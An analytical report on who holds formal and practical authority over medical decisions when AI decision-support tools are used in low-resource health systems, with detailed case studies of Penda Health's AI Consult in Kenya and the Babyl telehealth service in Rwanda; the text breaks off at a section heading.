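# Who holds authority over medical decisions when AI is used in low-resource health systems

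## Who may make a medical decision, and what AI changes

Authority over a medical decision is the right or power to decide what happens to a patient, such as which diagnosis is recorded, which drug the patient takes home and whether there is a referral. Most countries reserve much of that right for licensed professionals, with doctors at the top. This arrangement fits poorly in low-resource settings, where staff, equipment, money or regulatory capacity fall well short of need. Such settings also exist within middle-income countries. Over the past decade or so, companies, charities and health ministries have introduced artificial intelligence (AI) tools in these settings. Some read chest X-rays or photographs of the eye, some check clinicians' notes, and some answer patients directly. Many of the newer tools use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text and produces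 written answers. Critics object that the people who introduce these tools often don't specify who makes the medical decision, who can stop the tool and who is responsible for harm.

### A child with fever

Suppose a grandmother brings a feverish three-year-old to a rural clinic that has no doctor or laboratory and has run out of rapid malaria tests. Malaria, typhoid, meningitis and early sepsis can look almost the same at this stage, and meningitis can kill within about 24 hours. The health worker can give malaria tablets, add an antibiotic if the clinic has one, or send the child to a hospital several hours away.

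Several other people have a say. The grandmother has already made one decision by bringing the child, and she or the parents can refuse the journey. In some places relatives have great influence. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Mussie, 2026) cites a study in Ethiopia in which older patients and health professionals described families whose wishes could outweigh both the patient's preference and the practitioner's advice. A supervisor may overrule the health worker by telephone. The clinic's owner decides which medicines and supplies to stock and how many patients the health worker must see in a morning. A professional council can take away her licence. The health ministry writes the treatment guidelines, a device regulator decides which tests and medical software may be sold, and an insurer, if the family has one, decides whether to pay for a hospital bed. A foreign donor may also supply malaria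 drugs free of charge, which tilts the choice towards treating malaria if nobody supplies the antibiotic.

Only some of these people hold formal authority, which is the right, given by law, licence or office, to make a medical decision. Practical authority is the power to determine what happens to the patient, whoever holds the formal right. The donor is not allowed to treat anyone but has a good deal of practical authority over this child. A supervisor whose phone is switched off has only formal authority.

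### Licences, scope of practice and task-shifting

A licence admits a person to a health profession, and the scope of practice attached to it lists the acts that members of that profession may legally perform. *Artificial intelligence in primary care* describes the usual model, in which a physician evaluates the patient, makes a decision and takes professional responsibility for the outcome.

Few clinics like the grandmother's could run that way. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a report on a trial in Kenya. Much of Kenya's primary care therefore falls to clinical officers, licensed non-physicians with a three-year diploma who may diagnose and prescribe independently. Even clinical officers are scarce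 in many places. Across ten African countries, doctors and clinical officers make up 14% of health centre staff, according to *Human resource challenges in health systems*. In Nigeria they make up 1.3%, and nurses and midwives only another 10.7%.

Governments have responded with task-shifting, which means moving medical tasks from doctors to workers with shorter training. A review of 61 papers, reported in *Optimizing the roles of health workers to improve access to health services*, found task-shifting in 23 African countries, in fields including surgery, HIV treatment and mental health. Laws have not always been updated to match. Nurses who prescribe are central to South Africa's primary care, but *Nurse prescribing and dispensing in South Africa* identifies gaps in the legislation that lets them do it. *Nursing practices in Primary Health Care in rural areas* gives the example of Uganda,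 where nurses have prescribed HIV drugs and performed circumcisions without any formal extension of their scope of practice.

In Nigeria, practice can differ widely from the rules on who may make medical decisions. Community health workers there provide basic care and referral close to people's homes, and many hold a certificate or diploma after two or three years' study. National Standing Orders set out what they may do under physicians' instruction and supervision, and workers who keep to the Orders have legal protection. Ajisegiri, Abimbola and colleagues (2023), in *We just have to help*, surveyed 77 of these workers at 13 facilities in 2019. Only 36% worked where there was a doctor, and 16% received no supervision. The workers often went beyond the Orders, mostly to serve their community, and 44% routinely prescribed drugs for high blood pressure or diabetes, slightly more than the share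 with any formal training in doing so. Staff at the same facility sometimes disagreed about the reading at which high blood pressure begins. The percentages are only a rough guide, because the survey was small and the researchers did not pick the facilities at random. But the interviews leave little doubt that workers who go beyond the Orders to meet a need also lose their legal protection.

Hospital nurses sometimes perform procedures that are meant to be done by doctors. In *Exploring the complex realities of nursing work in Kenya*, a Kenyan nurse manager described a wound dressing that counts as a doctor's procedure. The doctors keep postponing it, and eventually the nurse on the ward does it.

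AI seldom replaces a doctor in low-resource health systems, because a doctor was seldom available before. The health workers who use it have less legal protection than doctors and fewer colleagues to ask for a second opinion.

### What the software changes

Most health AI is sold as clinical decision support, software that advises a health worker, who remains free to ignore it. Official guidance often also requires a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review the output before it takes effect. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, place such tools on a spectrum. It starts with reference databases that clinicians consult, followed by decision support, where the clinician interprets a recommendation and keeps responsibility for it. Semi-autonomous systems come next, and staff may act on their output without review because they are too busy or the reviewer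 is missing. At the far end, the system's output is final. Brown and Yamoah call a system an autonomous diagnostic agent when it meets three conditions: it analyses a patient's own data without a clinician's input at the time, its output is meant to lead to action, and no human review is required before that action.

They draw the line there because "accountability usually follows the decision-maker". A clinician who reviews and endorses the output answers for it. If nobody does, they argue, accountability becomes unclear and the patient has no recourse. An awkward consequence of this definition is that a program can move along the spectrum without any change to its code. The same program is decision support when the clinical officer checks its results, and close to autonomous when she is away and a clerk prints them.

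Even when a human reviews an AI's output, the review can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) describes two studies of India's Accredited Social Health Activists, community health workers who serve mainly rural areas. In the earlier study, which predates LLMs, the workers knew little about AI, welcomed it, and often assumed its outputs were infallible. In the later study, workers received health information from an LLM chatbot alongside short written cases. They preferred advice told as a story, and when given it, they relied on the chatbot uncritically in the most ambiguous cases. The later study used written cases rather than real patients, but there is also evidence from Kenya that clinicians sometimes follow harmful AI advice.

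Mussie observes that time pressure, thin staffing and the lack of a second opinion make reliance on AI rational in practice, even where it is ethically risky. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* lists what a person needs to have real control of a tool: competence, time, information, authority and an effective alternative. The health worker with the feverish child may have the authority, but she has perhaps five minutes, no laboratory result to check the software's suggestion against, and an alternative several hours away by road. A viewpoint in *The Lancet*, summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), goes further and calls much human review symbolic.

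Part of the decision is now made outside the clinic. A fever tool needs a rule for how sick a child must look before it recommends hospital. A low bar sends families on unnecessary journeys they cannot afford, while a high one can send a child with meningitis home. In screening software, the rule is an explicit number called the operating threshold, the score above which the software marks a person for further testing. Someone chose that number, perhaps an engineer on another continent. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) uses the term "unclaimed decision" for a choice about purpose, threshold, population or priority that no actor clearly takes responsibility for justifying to the public. The paper is about health institutions in general and takes most of its examples from rich countries, but the idea fits rural clinics at least as well, since people there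 are less likely to know that anyone made a choice.

### Four kinds of accountability

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026), written from a teaching hospital in Ghana, separates legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. People often treat these as one thing, which causes confusion. Agyei uses "accountability vacuum" to mean a gap in how people assign and carry out responsibilities. The phrase does not imply that no law applies.

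Suppose the clinic's software ranks malaria first, the health worker gives malaria tablets, and the child turns out to have meningitis. Legal liability concerns whether anyone must pay compensation or face a penalty. A court decides this after the harm has occurred, under negligence and product liability rules that differ between countries, and the contract between clinic and supplier may shift the cost. Professional accountability concerns whether the health worker acted competently, checked what the software showed her and kept a proper record. If her profession has a council, it can review her conduct. Institutional governance covers the clinic's duties to choose the tool carefully, supervise its use and monitor its performance. In regulatory oversight, public bodies decide whether a product may enter the market and monitor it afterwards. This oversight applies most clearly to software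 as a medical device, meaning software whose medical purpose brings it under medical-device law.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review centred on American hospitals, keeps the first three items on Agyei's list but replaces the regulator with the supplier's obligations (accuracy, updates, and openness about the product). These obligations matter a great deal for an imported tool, and a clinic's contract may be the only document that states them.

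The professional council, the courts, the clinic and the regulator can all fail the same child at once. The council may find that the health worker did what any colleague would have done, the family may have no money for a lawyer, the clinic may never have tested the software on local children, and the regulator may never have heard of it. The clinic may not even have decided to adopt the tool. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes how general-purpose AI comes to guide care through "workflow drift". When a health worker starts typing symptoms into a chatbot on her own phone, the clinic buys nothing, so no procurement committee reviews the tool.

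Developers also describe the regulatory gap. *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* draws on interviews with 21 people who research or build health AI. One team that offered to train regulators found that many did not know who was responsible for AI, and the team needed six or seven months to get a single agency talking. A developer in Mexico said that without a law, companies can either get approval elsewhere to win credibility at home or simply deploy, "because there is no authority to stop you". The first option resembles regulatory reliance, in which a regulator uses another regulator's assessment in place of a full one of its own, but in the Mexican account no domestic regulator looks at the foreign approval. With one to three interviews per country, these accounts are anecdotal, but they come from people who would have had to seek the approval.

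### Four deployment models

How far these problems can be fixed depends on the deployment model, meaning who builds, pays for, runs and uses a tool, and under what contract. Four models are common, and projects often mix them.

In the simplest arrangement, a clinic or chain of clinics builds or commissions its own AI tool, pays for it and gives it to its staff, as in the Kenyan trial. The managers who set the clinic's treatment rules can also change the tool or switch it off the same day, but they have the most reason to think well of it.

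Under a state contract, a ministry or public insurer pays a company to run the service. Citizens may then receive the tool as part of their public entitlement, which gives it a standing that no private clinic could confer. But the government's power over the tool is largely limited to what the contract says about data, performance and termination, and if the company fails, the service may end too.

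A donor programme usually starts with the choice of a disease to target. A foreign funder buys machines and software licences, often through an international agency, and local staff operate them. The disease, and sometimes the product, may be chosen before anyone talks to the clinics. A ministry that dislikes the terms can refuse, but it then loses the equipment.

The direct-to-patient model leaves out the health worker. Brown and Yamoah give the example of Ghana, where mobile operators and health platforms run chatbots that collect symptoms and return advice or a referral without a clinician. Large technology companies are moving in the same direction. According to Ahmed and Othman's *The AI Health Arms Race*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Apple all launched or extended health platforms in the first quarter of 2026. With a service like this on her phone, the grandmother might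 have set out a day earlier. But she might also have stayed at home, and then neither the supervisor nor the council would have learned of the case.

### The charge and the reply

Mussie makes the critics' case most forcefully, describing a company abroad that trains a model on data that includes few African patients and decides which outcomes count and how much risk is acceptable. The clinic that receives the model cannot audit or alter it, and overworked staff come to defer to it for the sensible reasons already given. The health worker is still formally in charge but has lost real authority over the decision. When a recommendation contributes to a bad outcome, she and her clinic must explain it, while the design, the intellectual property and the profits stay elsewhere.

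This charge does not depend on the AI being wrong, because a more accurate tool would increase deference to it and leave the division of blame unchanged. The argument is weaker because Mussie relies on concepts and constructed examples and does not measure how often authority actually shifts. Mussie accepts that the tools have potential where expertise is scarce and does not want them kept out, but asks that the same people hold both authority and responsibility.

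The reply begins with the care a child gets without AI. *Does high workload reduce the quality of healthcare?* reports that in four poor, rural regions of Senegal, families took only 51% of feverish children to a health provider, although care was free for under-fives. *Can patients improve the quality of care they receive?* cites earlier research in which only 4% of Senegal's public health workers could correctly diagnose a case of severe malaria, and 33% a case of diarrhoea with dehydration. These figures are some years old and come from one country, but they fit a wider pattern. The Kenyan trial report notes that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Where care is this limited, a tool that makes mistakes may still save lives, and delaying its use also harms people.

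The reply gives strong reasons to use the tools but little guidance on who should control them. A clinic can badly need the software and still have no way to correct it. If 96% of health workers cannot recognise severe malaria, as in the Senegalese figures, the case for giving them help is overwhelming, but they are also unlikely to catch the software's errors about malaria.

What can move the dispute along is detail about particular deployments, and five questions draw out most of it:

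1. Who may make the decision by law?
2. Who makes it in practice?
3. Who approved the tool, and on what evidence?
4. Who can change the tool or stop it?
5. Who answers to a patient who comes to harm?

People most often confuse the fourth power, withdrawing a tool, with the third, approving it. Liu and Liu treat the two as separate, and ask that a named person outside the team running the tool be able to trigger a review. Sometimes such a person exists but has no role in medical law. One developer in the interview study explained that in some communities a project has to win over the chiefs and opinion leaders before it can approach anyone else. A chief can therefore keep the software out of the village without having a licence to practise medicine.

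## Kenya: an AI tool that checks clinicians' notes

Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu County, has used an LLM to comment on its clinicians' notes since February 2024. Penda commissioned the tool, called AI Consult, itself. Researchers have studied it unusually closely, publishing a review of its early advice, a comparison covering almost 40,000 visits, a randomised trial with 9,691 patients and interviews with the staff who use it.

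Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, described one visit in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). A four-month-old boy came in with a fever and a stuffy nose, and she thought he had a cold. His heart rate was high, and a yellow box on her screen prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri listened to the heart, interpreted the sound and made the referral, so the decisions were hers, but she said that without the prompt she would have sent the child home.

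### Who supplies what

OpenAI supplies the model, GPT-4o, which Penda uses over the internet under a commercial licence. OpenAI keeps the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) private, so nobody in Kenya can inspect or alter them. EasyClinic, a company in Kolkata, India, supplies the electronic record where staff type their notes, and built its connection to OpenAI. Penda writes the instructions that tell the model what to look for. The clinical officer examines the patient, types the notes, reads the advice and decides what to do.

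Formal authority stays with the clinical officer. According to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the trial report, officers kept control of diagnosis, prescribing and referral, and full responsibility for managing the patient. Penda has considerable practical authority, because one change to the tool's instructions alters the advice every officer receives. It can also replace GPT-4o fairly easily, since the tool consists of a general-purpose model and written instructions. OpenAI's influence is less visible. Companies often update proprietary models, and an update can change how a clinic's tool behaves even when the clinic has changed nothing.

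### From a button to a background check

Version 1 gave advice only when the officer pressed a button in the patient's record and chose a type of response: a long commentary, a short summary or a management plan. In September 2024 Penda added a fourth option, a rating of the notes themselves. The system removed the patient's identity from the notes and sent them to the model, which replied with written advice.

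Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, counted 258,106 visits between February and the start of October 2024. Repeated training and peer support helped raise the share of visits in which staff used the tool from 4% to 47%. The researchers also gathered the views of 42 staff. Some officers used the tool for many tasks, others used it only for complex or ambiguous cases, and an officer might skip it when a complaint was familiar. The researchers concluded that clinicians who are wrongly confident will not use a tool that runs only on request.

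The staff liked the tool but had complaints. It sometimes recommended medicines unavailable in Kenya or tests that clinics of this size seldom run. It described a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. Its advice on fluids for dehydration and on diabetes drugs could differ from the Kenyan protocol, which worried officers who knew the protocol well.

Version 2, introduced in January 2025, no longer required the officer to ask for a check. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system sends the notes to the model whenever the officer finishes one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on. The model replies in under three seconds on average. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks moderate concerns that the officer may open or ignore. A red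 alert appears as a pop-up that the officer must view and acknowledge before continuing, but she may then leave her notes unchanged.

Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, however, the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back, so the team moved the check earlier.

Under version 1, the officer chose when to consult the model, much as she might consult a colleague. Under version 2, the system checks her work whether or not she wants a second opinion. She still writes down her own view first. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used the same order at two Nigerian clinics.

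Penda now decides what triggers a red alert through the wording of the tool's instructions. In early tests, red alerts appeared too often when parts of the patient's history were missing. Responding to them all would have drastically changed how staff took histories, so Penda relaxed that rule but still let missing vital signs trigger a red alert. These are medical judgements about what a clinician can safely omit, and they affect every visit. Critics worry about an engineer on another continent setting the threshold, but this concern applies less here because Penda's own clinical team set it, tested it with staff and could change it.

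Officers could ignore an alert, but their employer, Penda, also put pressure on them not to. It tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. In the first month this rate was about 35–40% both for officers who could see the alerts and for those who could not. Penda responded with coaching and peer champions, and told each clinician their own rate and which tenth they ranked in among their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed around 40% among the others.

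Korom and colleagues accept that a high rate could mean that an officer had read the alerts and deliberately disagreed. Their data suggest some of this disagreement was sound. Doctors who graded the visits without knowing about the tool found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits in which the diagnosis alert stayed red, compared with 21% of those that ended green. For treatment, the figures were 68% and 34%. But for tests, visits that ended red were no more likely to contain an error than those that ended green (29% and 31%). An officer could therefore fall in the rankings for leaving a red alert on a decision that independent doctors considered acceptable.

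### Harmful advice in 2024

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined version 1 in ordinary use. A panel of licensed Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. One doctor assessed each record, and a second independently assessed a random tenth. All the visits used the long commentary, which made up only 15% of uses in the study by Obong'o and colleagues, so the results may not hold for the short summary that staff preferred.

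The doctors found a safety concern in 547 (37%) of the officers' first drafts, most commonly an unsuitable medicine. Nearly all the tool's advice (99%) agreed with local guidelines, but 115 responses (7.8%) included a recommendation that the doctors considered potentially harmful. They classed 37 of these as major concerns and 78 as minor. Officers appeared to adopt this advice in their final notes in 67 visits, fully in 25 and partly in 42. Penda's follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

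Penda's quality team had earlier reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases from the first months of version 1 and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two reviews must have applied different standards or examined different kinds of response. Penda's leaders relied partly on the smaller review when they decided to give version 2 to half of their clinicians.

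Agweyu and colleagues' most striking comparison is that officers acted on 58% of the harmful advice (67 of 115) but only 22% of the beneficial advice (118 of 547). Neither number behind the 22% quite matches that description. The 118 are visits in which the advice removed a danger from the officer's draft, fully in 67 cases (the same number as above by coincidence) and partly in 51. The paper's abstract wrongly describes all 118 as fully resolved. The 547 are all the drafts with a safety concern, whether or not the tool gave useful advice about it.

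A better denominator would count only the visits in which the tool gave helpful advice about a danger. These were the 118 successes and another 362 visits in which the officer continued with a risky plan despite helpful guidance, which makes the uptake 25% of 480 visits. Using the paper's count of visits in which the tool did not reduce the risk would make the denominator 666 and the uptake 18%. Both figures are well below 58%.

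The reason is less clear. After the study, the researchers audited the cases that the doctors had flagged as major concerns. Many were matters of judgement, and one reviewer had flagged 10 of the 37. In most of the cases, the tool had failed to object to something, for example by endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the officer's draft.

This affects the comparison because an officer can leave her own mistake in place without doing anything. If she never reads the screen, the mistakes in her draft stay in the final notes. A mistake the tool approved may then count as harmful advice adopted, while one it corrected counts as good advice ignored. Officers made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of visits, so inertia probably explains part of the gap. The audit does not show how many of the 67 cases fit this pattern, but some clearly don't, such as a visit in which an officer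 followed harmful advice and prescribed an unsuitable antibiotic.

In total, the tool helped reduce a danger in 118 visits, and its harmful advice ended up in clinicians' notes in 67.

### Fewer errors in 2025

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at each of 15 clinics, so 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. Korom and colleagues had 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, grade the records of 5,666 visits. The main analysis covered visits from March onwards, after Penda had begun its coaching and rankings. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

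These are relative reductions. The study's figures imply that the graders found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and about half of visits with it. The graders' agreement on whether a treatment error was present was only modestly better than chance. In the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, and the true effect could easily have been zero. Penda's management of its staff may therefore have mattered as much as the software.

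The graders also saw only what clinicians had written. The tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and a better note can earn a better grade even if the patient receives the same care. Korom and colleagues raise a similar problem with a second set of ratings, produced by AI models. Those ratings generally showed larger benefits than the doctors' ratings, perhaps because an AI model had already assessed the notes as the clinicians wrote them.

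About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Around 60% of patients had no recorded outcome. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). A private clinic therefore has a commercial reason to give patients the medicines they expect, which limits how far an officer can act on medical judgement alone, with or without software.

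Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and reviewers concluded that the tool's advice had not caused harm in any of them. Two of the reports concerned deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, whose clinician did not have the tool. The system was running silently for comparison and generated several red alerts about the heart and lungs, which the clinician could not see. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. The alerts recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but they were not reliably visible at that early stage, and nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them. The software identified the danger in both cases, but its alerts did not affect either patient's care.

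### The 2026 trial

The randomised trial tested whether the tool helped patients. It ran from 22 April to 16 July 2025 at 16 Penda clinics. A statistician randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without version 2, and 9,691 patients enrolled. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level or emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the possible failures without knowing which officers had used the tool.

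Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. But after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

The trial report does not discuss why the two results point in opposite directions, but the likely reason is that randomising officers did not spread the two groups evenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the patients in the analysis and officers without it saw 401. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at the clinics where officers with the tool saw most of their patients, the raw total would make the tool look worse than it was.

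A tool can reduce treatment failures at every clinic and still look worse overall if the officers who have it see more patients at clinics where failure is more common. In a hypothetical example, treatment at one clinic fails in 3% of patients without the tool and 2.4% with it, and at a second clinic in 1% and 0.8%, a reduction of a fifth at each. Officers with the tool see 3,000 patients at the first clinic and 1,000 at the second, and record 80 failures, or 2.0%. Officers without it see 1,000 and 3,000, and record 60 failures, or 1.5%. Adjustment corrects this by comparing results within each clinic, but the study had fewer than 200 failures across 16 clinics, so the corrected estimate is imprecise.

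The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial and chief AI officer at the health nonprofit PATH, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial also could not rule out rare harms from the tool. The paper's abstract describes the assistance as safe, but its discussion warns against treating the lack of a difference between the groups as proof of equal safety.

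The notes did improve. In 2,000 visits that the family physicians reviewed, officers with the tool had 74% higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis and 71% higher odds for their treatment plan. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts this gain in its headline, but the trial found no difference in antibiotic use for fever, malaria prescribing, or the treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients.

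The trial probably underestimates how much the tool could help in a weaker clinic. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, so there was less room for improvement. Many officers in the comparison group had probably used version 1 of the tool, since Penda had offered it at all 16 clinics in 2024.

All three studies also tested an old model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in May 2024. (The trial report gives the release as May 2025, which cannot be right because the first patients enrolled in April.) Penda chose it partly for speed, because models that reason at length would have returned advice too late in the visit. Much stronger models are now available, so the trial's figures for the quality of the advice are out of date, but its evidence on how officers respond to advice may stay relevant for longer.

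### When the alert is red

The trial's review of 1,000 red alerts is the best evidence on whether the clinician decides. The family physicians rated the advice in each alert, then recorded whether the officer had followed it and whether that choice was clinically justified. They rated the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 alerts, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42.

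| What the officer did | Alerts | Choices the physicians considered justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |
| All alerts | 1,000 | 284 (28%) |

The officers departed from the software's advice, wholly or partly, in 805 of the 1,000 cases, so to that extent "the clinician decides" is accurate. But the physicians considered only 104 of those 805 departures (13%) justified.

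The officers were also an unreliable safeguard against bad advice. They followed 25 of the 42 unsafe alerts at least in part (60%) and rejected the rest. They followed 712 of the 918 sound alerts at least in part (78%). Uptake of harmful advice was almost the same as the 58% in the 2024 review, while uptake of good advice was far higher. There was no sign in the trial that officers prefer harmful advice, though it had only 42 unsafe alerts and the two studies measured uptake differently.

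Taken at face value, the table suggests that patients would have been better off if officers had followed every red alert. That would strengthen the case for giving the software more authority, or for requiring an officer to call a senior colleague before overriding it. But the physicians had to read the advice to rate it, so automation bias may have affected their view of the officer's choice. The doctors in the 2025 study, who did not know about the tool, were less critical of visits that ended in red, although they were answering a different question.

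The officer may also know things that aren't in the record, such as that the patient can't afford the test or that the pharmacy has run out of the recommended drug. One clinician in the 2025 survey also complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient vomited everything. In such cases, ignoring the alert may be right even though it looks careless in the record.

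Njeri told NPR that the tool's advice was helpful about half the time and seldom wrong, and that the tool was "like having a superior". Unlike a human superior, it cannot examine the patient and has no responsibility for the outcome.

### Consent, money and oversight

Patients had little say in the use of the tool. For the 2024 review, the ethics committee waived consent because the researchers used existing records without names. The 2025 study relied on Penda's general consent form, which covered research use of patients' data and follow-up calls. The committee required nothing further because it judged that the study did not change the care patients would otherwise have received. Patients were asked for written consent to take part in research on the tool only in the trial, where 322 of 10,913 eligible patients (about 3%) declined.

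Patients in the trial did not know whether their officer was using AI Consult, and none of them saw its advice. This kept the comparison fair, but it also meant that a patient could not ask why an officer had dismissed a red alert. Satisfaction scores were the same in both groups, which the trial report links to patients never seeing the screen. The scores therefore show that the tool did not disturb the visit, but not whether patients would accept its role if they saw the advice.

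The people who evaluated the tool often had ties to those who make or use it. OpenAI paid for the 2025 study, chose the doctors who graded the visits, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Ten of the study's 18 authors worked at Penda and seven at OpenAI. In the 2024 review, Penda's human resources department recruited the panel, and two of the four doctors who set the reference standard worked at Penda.

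The Gates Foundation funded the trial and PATH sponsored it, which made the study more independent of OpenAI. But two of its authors held stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice while the tool was in development. The trial team states that Penda chose OpenAI's model before OpenAI offered this support, and that OpenAI had no role in the study. Despite these ties, the 2024 review reported the harmful advice and the trial reported no clear benefit to patients. Researchers with no stake in Penda or OpenAI have not yet repeated the work elsewhere.

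Penda approved the tool for its own clinics. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the product fell outside its remit, so an ethics committee, the two county governments and the national research commission approved the trial, but only as a study. During the trial, an independent safety board received reports of every death and hospital admission and could recommend stopping. In routine care, Penda is responsible for this oversight, and its managers can read the model's output and switch it off.

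Agweyu and colleagues consider the regulatory status of such tools unsettled. They want continuous monitoring after deployment, as with new drugs, because models change and performance can drift. But they think developers and clinics have little reason to take on the extra work unless the law requires it. They also complain that regulatory uncertainty slows the spread of useful products.

Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital who was not involved in the trial, gave NPR a similar warning that oversight must continue because even approved AI can cause harm. In *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (Okumu, 2026), he argues that premature celebration is more dangerous than failure. Mateen is now working to bring the tool to other countries. The trial team has published AI Consult's full instructions, and OpenAI sells access to its models to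 anyone who accepts its terms, so another clinic could build a similar tool without Penda's audits, coaching or staff to review the alerts.

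## Rwanda: a private digital health service and what followed it

Penda's managers can rewrite their AI tool's instructions, or switch it off, without asking anyone. Rwanda's government never had that kind of control over Babyl, the local subsidiary of the British company Babylon Health. From 2016, Babyl's patients could dial a short code on any mobile phone, and a nurse or doctor in a Kigali call centre would call them back. In March 2020 the government signed a ten-year agreement to extend the service to the whole population, with public health insurance paying for most of it. The service stopped in September 2023, with more than six years of the agreement left.

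### How the service worked

A 2018 press release from Babyl announced the company's first national agreements, a memorandum of understanding with the Ministry of Health and a deal with the Rwanda Social Security Board (RSSB), which runs the public insurance schemes. The Gates Foundation helped fund the project. According to Transform Health's *Digital-First Integrated Care*, the ten-year agreement was based on a law that encouraged long-term partnerships between the state and private companies. Hospital + Healthcare's *Rwanda's digital health revolution* (2020) reports that community-based health insurance, which covers more than 84% of Rwandans, was to pay for every consultation.

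In *The Medium Matters*, Steiny Wellsjo, Gertler and colleagues (2025) describe what happened after a patient dialled. The patient booked an appointment through a text menu that worked on the most basic phone, then described the problem to a nurse or general practitioner in a voice call. The clinician could give advice, prescribe, or order a laboratory test. If the problem needed a physical examination, or fell outside the conditions that Babyl's licence covered, the clinician referred the patient to a health facility. For medicines and tests, the patient received a code by text message and took it to a partner pharmacy or laboratory, often inside a public health centre, where a Babyl agent helped redeem it.

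Babyl didn't treat long-term illnesses such as diabetes. The government's partnership set the minimum patient age at 12, though Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues give it as 16, so the grandmother would still have had to take the feverish three-year-old to the clinic.

Clinicians held formal authority over each patient, and the Rwanda Medical Council or another Rwandan authority could discipline them. The 2018 press release stressed that the Council licensed Babyl's doctors. Babylon, based in Britain, owned the software. RSSB paid the bills, and the public health centres dispensed many of the drugs but had no part in the consultation. The ministry's power over the arrangement depended on its agreement with the company.

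### How many people used it

Published totals for Babyl range from 2 million to 2.8 million users and from 1 million to 4.5 million consultations. Much of the variation comes from the date of the count. In March 2020, the Rwanda Development Board's *Government of Rwanda, Babyl partner to provide digital healthcare to all Rwandans* (2020) reported 2 million registered users and more than 1 million consultations. By August 2023, The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023) reported about 2.5 million users and 3.5 million consultations, matching the figures on Babyl's website.

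*Building Equitable, Nationwide Healthcare in Rwanda* gives the highest totals, 2.8 million users and 4.5 million consultations, counted from 2016. It was written by members of Babyl's former team, who now offer to build similar services elsewhere. Babyl's administrative records contain 3.9 million consultations from 2019 to September 2023, which would leave about 600,000 for the first three years, a plausible number for a service that had passed 1 million by early 2020. The company's figure of 3.5 million was probably rounded and out of date.

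*Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (Furere, Absolomon and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about half of the 2 million people enrolled by August 2020 had sought care through the service. Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues estimate that Babyl handled almost 10% of all outpatient consultations during their fieldwork in 2022 and early 2023, and 25% by 2024. The first estimate is credible, but the second is hard to accept because Babyl had closed by 2024.

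### How much the AI decided

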